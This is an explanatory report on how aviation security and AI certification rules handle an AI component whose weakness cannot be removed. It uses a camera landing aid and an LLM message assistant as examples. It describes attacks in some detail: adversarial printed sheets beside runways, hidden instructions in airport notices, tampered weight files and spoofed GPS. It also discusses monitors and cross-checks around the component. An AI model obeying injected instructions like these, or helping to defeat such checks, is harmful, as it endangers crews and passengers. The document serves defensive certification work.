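Newer models resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero after 100, where the formula would give 9.5%. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

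Other figures leave out the number of attempts. OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness to indirect injection for GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the remaining 2.87% were an independent chance on every attempt, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. If it came from a few scenarios in which the defense always fails, 100 attempts would be hardly more likely to succeed than one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the percentages for that earlier model describe success across OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. One cannot rank developers by such figures either, because, as VentureBeat explained in another article, a score against known attacks and a success rate for an attacker who adapts measure different things.

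If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all future attacks, an authority could conclude from zero successes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.3% of those attacks would succeed. Willison (2026) discusses a larger trial, in which about 6,000 attempts failed against an email assistant built on Opus 4.6. The same calculation gives a limit of about one in 2,000, but the next attacker may know something that the previous ones did not. Willison takes the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against any use where one injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail.

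An attacker may also make many attempts without leaving a trace in service. With a copy of the landing aid, or a similar network they have trained, they can try 10,000 patterns at home and take only the best one to the airport. Locking the attacker out after a few failed attempts would not help here, although it works for passwords, which the attacker has to guess on the real system.

### One input and every copy

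Every aircraft of a type may carry the same network. Random failures of the landing aid would be spread over the fleet. If the aid failed independently on one landing in 10,000, the chance of it failing on ten particular landings would be 10⁻⁴⁰. An attacker who put a sheet beside the runway could mislead it on all ten in one evening. Similarly, one poisoned airport notice would reach the message assistant of every crew bound for that airport.

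Duplication inside the aircraft has the same problem. If two landing aids are each wrong on one landing in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one landing in 100 million. But two identical networks that receive the same image will both be wrong on one in 10,000, the same rate as a single network. Slightly different camera angles would help a little. The concept paper tells applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care that the errors are uncorrelated.

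Using different networks is better, but engineers should not assume that these fail independently either. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. Conventional software has a similar problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million test cases in 1986, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Checking two networks for shared errors on ordinary images is worthwhile, but it cannot rule out a single pattern that fools both.

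### What testing cannot show even without an attacker

Even if nobody ever attacked a system, its manufacturer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years, to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Running 1,000 copies side by side would cut this to 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the obvious alternative of combining several less reliable versions and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

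Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who knows nothing else about a program, and has watched it run for t hours without a failure, should give it a chance of

t / (t + s)

of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as good development practice or experience with similar products, could close the gap, and found that it helps but falls far short of one in a billion. A program may well be that reliable, but nobody can demonstrate it by these means.

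Both results apply to tests that sample the inputs the system will meet in service. An attacker violates that condition too, so even 340,000 years of uneventful flying would be little evidence of how the system would behave on the first day somebody lays out a sheet.

### Difficulty in place of probability

Security engineers therefore tend to describe how hard an attack is by its cost, the access and skill it requires, and how much opportunity the attacker has. Avionics security rules turn similar factors into a score. On such a scale, an attack on the landing aid would probably rank harder than one on the message assistant, because the attacker must get close to the runway.

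Such descriptions rank attacks but don't predict how often they will happen, and the ranking can change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, including prompt injections. Once software can do this work, attackers need much less skill. Random failures, such as a pump wearing out, do not become more frequent when someone publishes a tool.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk of attack can still be combined with failure rates. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security against attacker effort, as reliability is measured against time, by estimating the chance of a breach for a given amount of effort. They left many questions open, including how to measure effort. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues argued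 that probabilities from expert judgement are useful for comparing defences even when the adversary is intelligent. Louis Anthony Cox had objected in 2008 to the common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, because attackers respond to the defences they see, so their choice of target is not a fixed input. If an airport is left unguarded because an analyst rated it an unlikely target, an attack on it becomes more likely.

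For certification, Cox's objection seems decisive against writing "one attack in 10 million hours" into a fault tree. An engineer can still set the probability of a successful attack to 1 and use failure rates only for the equipment that must then prevent an accident, as long as the attacker cannot affect that equipment. But a persistent attack changes the result. Suppose a monitor, a simpler device that checks the landing aid, has an undetected fault on one landing in 1,000. At a runway with 100 landings a day, a sheet that stays on the grass will affect an unprotected aircraft after about ten days on average.

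## How avionics security rules treat a known weakness

European rules let a manufacturer leave a known security weakness in an airliner if nobody can exploit it to cause an unacceptable effect. American practice is similar, although the FAA still applies it one project at a time. Both systems grade how hard an attack would be, so they don't need a failure rate for attackers. But they were designed with viruses and intruders on the aircraft's networks in mind, and are awkward to apply to a printed sheet beside a runway.

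### The rules and the standards behind them

Manufacturers used to protect critical avionics by keeping them physically and logically apart from everything else, as Blecken, Hintze and God explain in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*. That became impractical when aircraft began exchanging data with airlines, satellites and passengers' devices. The FAA responded with special conditions, beginning with the Boeing 787. It issued 68 sets of them for cybersecurity from 2013 to 2022.

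In 2016 a working group of industry and government experts recommended a permanent rule. EASA adopted the group's wording in 2020 as CS 25.1319, part of its specifications for large aeroplanes. The rule requires the manufacturer to protect the aircraft from *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction*, aviation's legal term for a cyberattack that could affect an aircraft's safety. The manufacturer must do this by showing that the security risks have been identified, assessed and "mitigated as necessary".

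The FAA proposed an equivalent rule in August 2024, in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), but has been slow to finish it. In June 2025 an FAA official told the committee that writes the security standards that the final rule should be published in January 2026, according to minutes from RTCA (2025), the American standards body. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, reported on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office. In July, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, still treated the rule as a proposal. In mid-September, the only final rule listed in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) was about cockpit voice recorders.

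The FAA still issues special conditions, including a set in June 2026 for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200 (*Special Conditions*, 2026). Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised outside access, including access that maintenance might make possible. It must also assess the security threats, protect the aircraft against all their adverse impacts, and give the airline procedures for keeping the protections effective.

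These requirements are short, and the detail is in the supporting documents. Those with an ED number come from EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, and each has an American version with a DO number and the same technical content.

| Document | Purpose | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CS 25.1319 | European requirement for large aeroplanes | 2020 |
| AMC 20-42 | EASA's accepted way to comply | 2020 |
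| ED-202B / DO-326B | The security process: what to do and when | 2024 |
| ED-203A / DO-356A | Methods for carrying out the process | 2018 |
| ED-204A / DO-355A | Security after entry into service | 2020 |
| ER-042 / RR-003 | Answers to industry's questions about the standards | 2026 |

EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (ED-202B) replaced ED-202A in October 2024, but AMC 20-42 still recognised the older edition in July 2026, according to Papageorgiou's *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (2026). EASA has been revising AMC 20-42 to recognise the new edition, and in June 2025 the revision had no release date. The difference between the editions matters little for a first approval, because the main changes concern how to analyse the security impact of later modifications, which would include retraining a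 neural network.

EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (ER-042, 2026) does not change what an applicant has to show. It contains answers of up to two pages and some longer discussion papers on difficult parts of ED-203A. EUROCAE states that the answers do not affect compliance.

### The risk assessment

EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out the assessment in roughly these steps:

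1. The applicant describes the security environment, meaning the outside organisations and processes on which the aircraft's security depends.
2. It lists the assets, such as functions, equipment and data, that an attack could affect.
3. It traces the attack paths by which someone could reach each asset.
4. It works out the *threat condition*, the harmful state that an attack could bring about, and gives it a severity. The severity classes are those used for failures, from minor to catastrophic.
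5. It evaluates the level of threat, taking account of the protection already in place.
6. It combines the severity with the difficulty of the attack and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
7. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds protective measures, evaluates how effective they are, and returns to step 6. It repeats this until all the residual risks are acceptable.

Engineers record each case as a *threat scenario*, which Blecken and colleagues describe as consisting of an origin, vulnerabilities, an attack path, any security measures on that path, and the resulting threat condition.

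How much risk is acceptable depends on the aircraft. EASA's example is an attack with a major effect, which may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. Lomas (2025), who works for a security testing firm, explains in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* that only threat conditions classed as major or worse have to go through ED-203A. For small aeroplanes, the *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* requires applicants to address only hazardous and catastrophic threat conditions.

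The certification authority makes the final judgement. According to GAO, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and the applicant's risk assessment, approve the test plans and examine the results. The applicant must mitigate any potential risks to the FAA's satisfaction before certification.

### A test of the attack path

Under AMC 20-42, the assessment should show either that the systems have no identifiable vulnerabilities or that nobody can exploit the vulnerabilities to create a hazard or cause a failure with an unacceptable effect. A landing aid with an irreducible weakness cannot meet the first condition, but its maker could still show that it meets the second.

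The standards also focus on the aircraft. The stated purpose of the ED-202A process is to establish that the aircraft stays in a condition for safe operation when somebody interferes with it. The finished product should be "acceptably free of known and exploitable vulnerabilities", which allows a known vulnerability that an attacker cannot usefully exploit.

The American special conditions are worded more strictly and require Honeywell to protect the 757 from "all adverse impacts". But the FAA does not seem to read this as a demand for perfection. Its proposed rule would require manufacturers to mitigate risks only "as necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness", which it describes as the same substantive requirement. The FAA also accepts that manufacturers need to protect against a vulnerability only if it may affect the aircraft's safety. A credit card reader in the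 cabin may put passengers' data at risk, but the airworthiness rules do not apply to it unless an attacker could use it to reach something that matters for flight.

Regulators have also corrected unsafe conditions by blocking a route of access. In February 2026 the FAA ordered locks on network ports in certain Bombardier aeroplanes to prevent unauthorised access, as the National Law Review reported in *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes*.

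Engineers can deal with a known vulnerability in four ways, according to *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021), written for a British aerospace research programme. They can fix it, put a security measure in front of it that is strong enough for the hazard, rely on a mechanism at a higher level of the aircraft to handle the consequences, or accept it because the calculated risk of exploitation is low enough. Unless they fix it, they must record it in a file called the vulnerability dossier.

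An irreducible weakness cannot be fixed, and accepting it as low risk is a poor choice because that depends on predicting what attackers will manage to do. The remaining options are a barrier in front of the component or a mechanism behind it. A barrier works well if attackers have to come through a network port, but badly if the component has to accept input from the open world, as a runway camera does.

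AMC 20-42 is less clear about how certain the applicant has to be. Its general principle is that vulnerabilities "cannot be exploited" to unacceptable effect, which sounds absolute. But the steps that follow grade risks and stop when the residual risk is acceptable, so a vulnerability would be accepted if it were difficult enough to exploit. The two readings differ much more for a manipulable AI component than for ordinary software, where engineers can usually make an attack very difficult. The stricter reading is safer for the AI component, and would still allow it if the applicant showed that a successful manipulation cannot have an unacceptable effect.

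### Scores and assurance levels

Lomas describes three factors that analysts use to grade an attack. *Preparation* ranges from public information to insider knowledge. The *window of opportunity* ranges from any time to only a specific phase of flight. *Execution* ranges from a layperson with standard tools to an expert with custom-built ones. The resulting level of protection runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). Analysts must calculate it for every route through the aircraft's systems, since an intruder who controls one device may use it to reach the next.

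The score is a structured judgement rather than a measurement, so a path that scores 20 is not twice as hard to attack as one that scores 10. Because GAO found no reports of a successful cyberattack on avionics, there is little experience to check the scores against, and nobody knows how well they predict what real attackers can do.

*Security assurance levels*, from 0 to 3, indicate how much confidence engineers need in a protective measure, such as a filter or a signature check. The level determines how many of ED-203A's 39 assurance objectives the developer has to meet. Thirty-two of the objectives apply to individual pieces of software or hardware as well as to larger systems. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E.

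Security assurance levels are assigned to protective measures. If the designers of the landing aid rely on a separate device to catch its errors, that device needs the high level. The network would need a level only if the designers counted its own resistance to attack as a protection, which would be unwise because nobody can remove the weakness. ED-203A still requires them to look for vulnerabilities in the network and evaluate their effect on safety, because this requirement covers assets as well as security measures.

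### Refutation

Ordinary verification checks that a system meets its requirements. *Refutation* is a separate set of activities in which testers act as attackers and try to show that unwanted behaviour is possible. If they fail after a serious effort, this is evidence that the system is secure. ED-203A offers refutation as an alternative to exhaustive testing, and its definition refers only to "an acceptable level of confidence".

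The testers first analyse the system for new vulnerabilities. They then test how exposed each vulnerability is and challenge its earlier evaluation. They follow a written plan and explain any discrepancies. Their methods include penetration testing, in which they try to break in, and fuzzing, in which a program feeds the system many mutated inputs and monitors it for abnormal behaviour. They may also analyse the code or use formal proofs.

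Butcher gives an example of what verification can miss. A set of tests meets one of DO-178C's strictest criteria for covering the decisions in a program's code, and it finds no faults. When the testers run the same cases again without resetting the program in between, a memory error appears. ED-203A warns that in some known cases, engineers believed they had fixed a vulnerability, but new attacks showed years later that it was still there. The broken defences against prompt injection followed the same pattern over a much shorter time.

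When a component has an irreducible weakness, the testers already know they can fool it, so showing this again to the authority proves little. They should attack the protections around the component by trying to get a false runway position past the cross-check and into the autopilot. It is unsettled how much of this testing is enough. The research programme behind Butcher's report identified the amount and quality of refutation testing as a gap in ED-203A. Butcher offers planning questions to help fill that gap but doesn't specify a number of hours or attacks.

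### The landing aid on two attack paths

In an aircraft that relies solely on the camera-based landing aid described earlier, the asset is the runway position that the aid reports. The threat condition is a wrong position just before touchdown, which is catastrophic. There are two attack paths. An attacker can place a patterned sheet on the grass to mislead the network through the camera, or alter the file of learned numbers that maintenance staff load into the aircraft so that the network misplaces a particular runway.

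Suppose each of the three factors earns up to 10 points, and a path needs 21 points if its worst effect is catastrophic and 11 if it is major. All the scores and thresholds here are illustrative and do not come from ED-203A.

| Factor (illustrative scores) | Marking, unprotected | Marking, with measures | Loaded data, unprotected | Loaded data, with signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
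| Window of opportunity | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Execution | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 15 | 23 |

The attack path through the loaded data starts with a score of 15 because the attacker needs to know the file format, act before or during a loading session, and understand the network well enough to alter it without obvious damage. A score of 15 is too low when the effect could be catastrophic, so the applicant adds a digital signature that the aircraft checks before accepting the file. The attacker then also has to steal the supplier's signing key or defeat the check, which raises the score to 23.

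Engineers designed the standards for this kind of problem, but some issues remain unresolved. Participants at the 2025 standards meeting said that some older equipment cannot check signatures, so someone must check them before the file reaches the aircraft. They also discussed ground equipment that connects to an aircraft's data loader without meeting the security standard for operators. One participant said that the current documents do not cover databases adequately. The applicant and the authority would therefore need to agree early on whether a file of learned numbers counts as software or as data. A valid signature proves only that the file came from the supplier, not that the network in it works well.

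The score starts at 9. Methods for designing such patterns are public, a printer is cheap, and the printed sheet can lie in the grass for days. The applicant could keep the network's design confidential, ask airports to inspect the ground near the threshold, and train the network on adversarial examples. These measures raise the score to 13, but some of that gain is doubtful because the manufacturer does not control the airports, and Boeing acknowledged at the 2025 meeting that many assumptions about operators had never been validated. Recording the camera images would help investigators after an accident, but the committee agreed that logging does not count as a preventive measure.

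Further measures of this kind are unlikely to add another 8 points, since no known method makes the network robust. The applicant can still change what happens when the attack succeeds. Suppose the aircraft compares the position calculated from the camera with one from a radio landing system, which a sheet on the grass does not affect. If the two disagree, the crew abandons the approach. The worst effect of the marking might then be a sudden climb away from the runway at low height. If the authority classes that effect as major, 13 points are enough. The comparison becomes the security measure, so it needs an assurance level and a refutation team. The applicant would have to score separately the attack path in which someone also falsifies the radio signal.

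If somebody published a program that designed effective sheets for this kind of network, the preparation score might drop from 5 to 2. The total would then be 10, and the unchanged aircraft would no longer pass. A cautious authority could decide to give no credit for the difficulty of fooling the network. Only the 4 points for the window of opportunity would remain, and the applicant would have to reduce the worst effect to minor, perhaps by detecting the disagreement early enough for a routine go-around. This takes more engineering, but the approval would then remain valid after the next advance in attack methods.

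### Satellite signals, painted markings and ordinary messages

These rules apply only to attacks that count as intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The FAA's proposal uses RTCA's definition of the term, which is a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action involving unauthorised access to information or aircraft system interfaces, or their unauthorised use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification or destruction. The definition includes malware and "the effects of external systems" but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

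False satellite navigation data seem to be covered, because the FAA lists digital data from GPS, and from the satellite systems that broadcast corrections to it, among the possible sources of vulnerability. The definition therefore includes transmitting a false position, though it excludes jamming the real signal. The words "denial" and "disruption" could describe jamming, so its exclusion looks like a practical division of responsibility. A receiver that has lost its signal can usually report the loss, which the ordinary safety assessment already has to consider. A false signal is worse because the receiver goes on working normally. Attacks that rebroadcast recorded genuine signals with a delay are harder to classify, because they shift the calculated position without changing any of the digital data.

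It is less clear whether the definition covers a painted marking. The marking resembles a false satellite signal, since in both cases the attacker does not tamper with the aircraft but gives a working sensor misleading input. The camera is arguably an aircraft system interface, and nothing in the definition except the term itself requires the attacker to use electronics. It would also be odd to cover a pattern projected onto the runway but not the same pattern in paint.

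On an ordinary reading, the term still probably doesn't cover paint. It contains the word "electronic", and the ten sources of vulnerability that the FAA lists are all software, devices, networks or digital data. In explaining the 757 conditions, the FAA refers to unauthorised "wired or wireless electronic connections", and paint is neither. The exclusion of physical attacks is ambiguous. One passage of the FAA's proposal excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", which could mean only attacks that overwhelm or damage equipment. Another excludes physical attacks *or* jamming, which is broader.

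If paint falls outside the definition, it may fall outside both the safety and security assessments. Butcher points out that established safety processes deal with environmental hazards and failing parts, not intentional disruption. The safety engineers could leave the sheet to the security team, which could reply that it isn't a cyberattack. The authority can prevent this, because it must still find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, and it can write a special condition that explicitly covers manipulation through the camera. EASA has also drafted security objectives specifically for AI. An applicant would still do well to include the marking in the security assessment, because no other established process considers an attacker's intentions.

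The term "unauthorised" is not always easy to apply to messages. A forged clearance is the easy case, because the sender has no right to use the channel. In September 2026, GAO warned in another report, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, that the text applications pilots and controllers use are open to spoofing, partly because of weak authentication. An attacker could, for example, send fraudulent clearance cancellations. Better authentication would help a great deal.

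Authenticating the sender would not help if the sender is genuine. Suppose an airport employee copies a contractor's text into a notice, and the text contains a hidden instruction for the message assistant. The employee has permission to send notices and uses the right channel, and every signature is valid. Whether the hidden instruction counts as unauthorised depends on whether permission to send a notice includes permission to direct the software that reads it.

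The standards offer a way to settle this in advance. Under ED-202A, a weakness counts as a vulnerability if someone could exploit it to cause a security breach or violate the system's security policy. The applicant can propose that policy, which could state that airport notices may inform the crew but may never cause the assistant to draft a clearance reply or change a flight plan. A notice that caused either action would then violate the policy, whoever sent it, and the attack would belong in the risk assessment.

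## What AI rules demand of the component and of the system

The avionics security standards were written for ordinary software and networks, but authorities and standards bodies have since drafted rules specifically for AI. An applicant whose component cannot be made robust needs to know whether each rule requires the model itself to resist attack or allows the surrounding system to provide the protection. None of the rules discussed here requires a model that cannot be fooled. In aviation, the limits on how critical an AI component may be are a greater obstacle than the security clauses.

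### EASA's security objectives

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, is guidance and has no legal force of its own. EASA can still apply its objectives to a particular project through special conditions, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain. Three of the objectives concern information security:

- **IS-01:** the applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning.
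- **IS-02:** the applicant documents how it will mitigate those risks.
- **IS-03:** the applicant shows that its security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

For IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants consider evasion (its word for adversarial input), data poisoning and *oracle* attacks. In an oracle attack, an attacker sends the model many carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs to copy the model or prepare a better evasion attack. For IS-02, EASA refers applicants to a list of controls from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which includes adding adversarial examples to the training data.

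These objectives require the applicant to find the risks, plan for them and check the plan, but they set no robustness score that the model must reach. EASA explains in the same chapter that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and it expects the protection of an AI application to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to make these systems resilient and "capable of failing safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks. This is a demand on the system, since it matters only if an attack gets past the model's own defences. The applicant must still test the model against adversarial cases, but a bad result does not automatically end the application for certification.

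### Whether a monitor can make up for a weak model

One restriction in the concept paper seems to rule this out. EASA's framework includes a block called "AI safety risk mitigation", for cases where engineers cannot fully explain what happens inside a model. A typical measure is to monitor the model's output and switch to a traditional backup when something looks wrong. This block may only make up for partial coverage of the objectives on explainability and on *learning assurance*, the evidence that the training process was sound. The block may not compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics.

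On a strict reading of the rules, a model that attackers can fool has an information security gap that the applicant cannot fill with a monitor. The component could then never be approved, however well the monitor worked.

The wording better fits a narrower reading, in which the applicant may not compensate for partial coverage of *objectives*. The security objectives are to identify, mitigate and verify, so an applicant could cover all three by recording that a printed sheet can fool the landing aid, adding a cross-check against a radio landing system, and showing that the cross-check works. Under this reading, an applicant still could not skip the security analysis because the aircraft had a monitor.

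Two other parts of the concept paper support the narrower reading. The restriction also covers the safety assessment, yet EASA's example of how to do one lets engineers handle high model errors through the system's architecture. EASA also asks for systems that fail safely when attacked, which it would have little reason to do if it accepted only models that resist every attack.

EASA suggests meeting IS-02 by adding controls specific to machine learning to the existing ones. A radio cross-check is not specific to machine learning, so it may not be enough on its own. However, EASA's suggestion is only an anticipated means of compliance, and an applicant could follow it by training the network on adversarial examples, then rely on the cross-check for attacks that still succeed. The restriction therefore probably allows a component whose weakness cannot be removed, as long as that weakness has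 been assessed. EASA has not said this explicitly, so an applicant would be wise to get its agreement before building an aircraft that depends on this interpretation.

The heading the applicant chooses also affects the testing. If the applicant presents the cross-check as a safety risk mitigation, engineers will mainly test it with unusual images that were not designed to deceive. If the applicant presents it as a security control, testers must also try to defeat the network and the cross-check together. The same equipment could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

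### The limit on criticality

EASA will initially accept only applications whose *AI/ML constituent* (roughly, the model and the software or hardware that runs it) contains nothing at assurance level A or B. If an aircraft relied solely on the landing aid, the aid would need level A, so EASA would reject it even if no attacker could fool it.

Adding a monitor may not lower the assurance level required of an AI component. Conventional practice sometimes lets engineers assign a lower level to one part of a system if an independent part can also prevent the accident. EASA's concept paper rules out such reductions for items "within AI/ML constituents". Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a machine-learning element can't be assigned a lower level just because it belongs to a larger system. Read literally, though, the sentence applies only to items inside the constituent, so engineers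 could still assign the whole constituent a lower level, such as C, because conventional equipment outside it protects the aircraft.

This may be the most important ambiguity in the concept paper for the landing aid. On the literal reading, a manufacturer could propose a protected version for approaches where an undetected error would be catastrophic, but on the stricter reading it would have to wait until EASA lifts the limit. EASA has promised to reconsider the limit once it has more experience with machine learning.

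The message assistant falls outside Issue 02. The document covers machine learning, including deep learning, but EASA classes large language models with hybrid AI, which it left for later.

### What EASA has proposed since

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first draft regulation on AI. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains the cybersecurity requirement. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The comment period ended in March 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

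If adopted, the proposed requirements would have a firmer legal footing than the concept paper, but they may not settle whether the component or the system must withstand an attack. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as independent of technology, so they are unlikely to specify how well a neural network must resist an attack that uses a printed sheet. The accompanying means of compliance and the later rules for each area would probably have to specify that. The terms of reference for the work also list the EU regulation on how aviation organisations manage information security, so EASA has at least included security in the task.

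Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3 applications, or "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. At the lower levels, a pilot who notices a wrong runway position can take over, but without a pilot, automatic equipment has to detect the error and respond.

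An applicant cannot simply name the crew as the protection, even with a pilot present. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A crew could hardly be expected to catch a plausible error in the last seconds before touchdown. In the same paper, EASA lists large language models among emerging technologies for discussion, so the message assistant does not yet have a settled European certification route.

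### The joint industry standard

Industry and the authorities have been working since 2019 on a standard that could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. It missed that target. EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026), and the working group's EUROCAE page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

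The first edition of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will not help much with adversarial input. Information security is out of scope, according to the committee's presentation to the FAA. The standard covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and then frozen, and it may not be used for components above level C. The committee approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025. A month later, the subgroup was still writing its charter and planned to start by looking for gaps in the existing guidance.

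The presentation treats machine learning as safe when its performance meets set thresholds, and it accepts some error. Measured performance is an average, so a manufacturer could meet every objective in the first edition and still know very little about how well the landing aid resists an adversarial printed sheet. The avionics security standards would have to cover such attacks.

The committee also told the FAA that a deployed model counts as software, and that it can qualify even if it has *open problem reports*, which record known defects that remain in software at the time of approval. Authorities accept software with such reports if the remaining defects are safe to leave. But the reports normally describe departures from what the software should do, and developers expect to fix many of these defects later, so they may not suit a weakness that cannot be removed. An applicant who used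 one for such a weakness would still need to show what protects the aircraft.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA writes general guidance before approving products, while the FAA learns from individual projects and generalises afterwards. Under the roadmap's seven guiding principles, the FAA prefers existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate, starts with less critical uses, and separates "learned" models, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, which continue to change. Both the landing aid and the message assistant are learned models.

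None of the seven principles specifically addresses attacks. The FAA settles novel questions with each applicant in an *issue paper*, which records an agreed way of showing compliance. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. To start the process, it described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results.

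That project offers little guidance for a camera or a text reader. Its network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing, so engineers could already work out the right answers, and bad advice from the network has only a minor effect. For the landing aid, the applicant and the FAA would have to decide in an issue paper how well the network must resist adversarial input and how much of the protection other equipment may provide. They could accept a weakness that cannot be removed, but the applicant cannot know the terms in advance.

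### Overarching properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a different basis for approving unconventional software. Under the *overarching properties*, a product is acceptable if its developer can show that it has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers defined is what the product's users and other stakeholders actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
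- **Innocuity:** nothing in the product beyond what that behaviour requires has an unacceptable effect.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. General Electric companies did the work with FAA sponsorship, but it is not FAA policy. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assumed level A because a failure could be catastrophic.

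Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers cannot trace the parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues argue from the network's effects instead. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then address each one with a requirement on either the network's own software or the equipment that receives its output. The researchers concede that a network will sometimes be wrong on a normal image and that its own software may not detect the error, so other equipment has to catch it. The same reasoning applies to an attacked image.

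The example does not cover attackers. Its training data requirement includes only "non-adversarial" variations. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. If an attacker painted a false centreline and the three networks were copies of one another, all three might report the same wrong position, and the crew would get no warning because the inputs agreed. To repair the argument, the engineers could add this case to their list and require a comparison with a source that does not use cameras.

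For correctness, Paul and colleagues take foreseeable operating conditions to include all known normal and abnormal ones. If a known attack is an abnormal condition, a network that is supposed to report the true position fails the correctness test whenever the attack works, even if a monitor elsewhere catches the error. The engineers could avoid this by requiring the network to be accurate only on images that nobody has manipulated, and requiring the whole system never to steer by a position that fails an independent check. This division is legitimate only if somebody then demonstrates that the system meets its requirement, because the network's requirement no longer covers the attack.

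### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes many safety components, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under its fifth paragraph, these systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for listed attacks, including adversarial examples.

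The duty applies to the AI *system*, so whether the provider meets it can depend on where the provider draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the network and its software, an attacker who changes the reported runway position has altered its output. If the system also includes the cross-check, its output is the position that passes the check, and the attack may not have affected it. The wider boundary is easier to defend if the provider supplies, tests and documents the parts together. It would look contrived if the cross-check were another company's equipment that an airline might not install.

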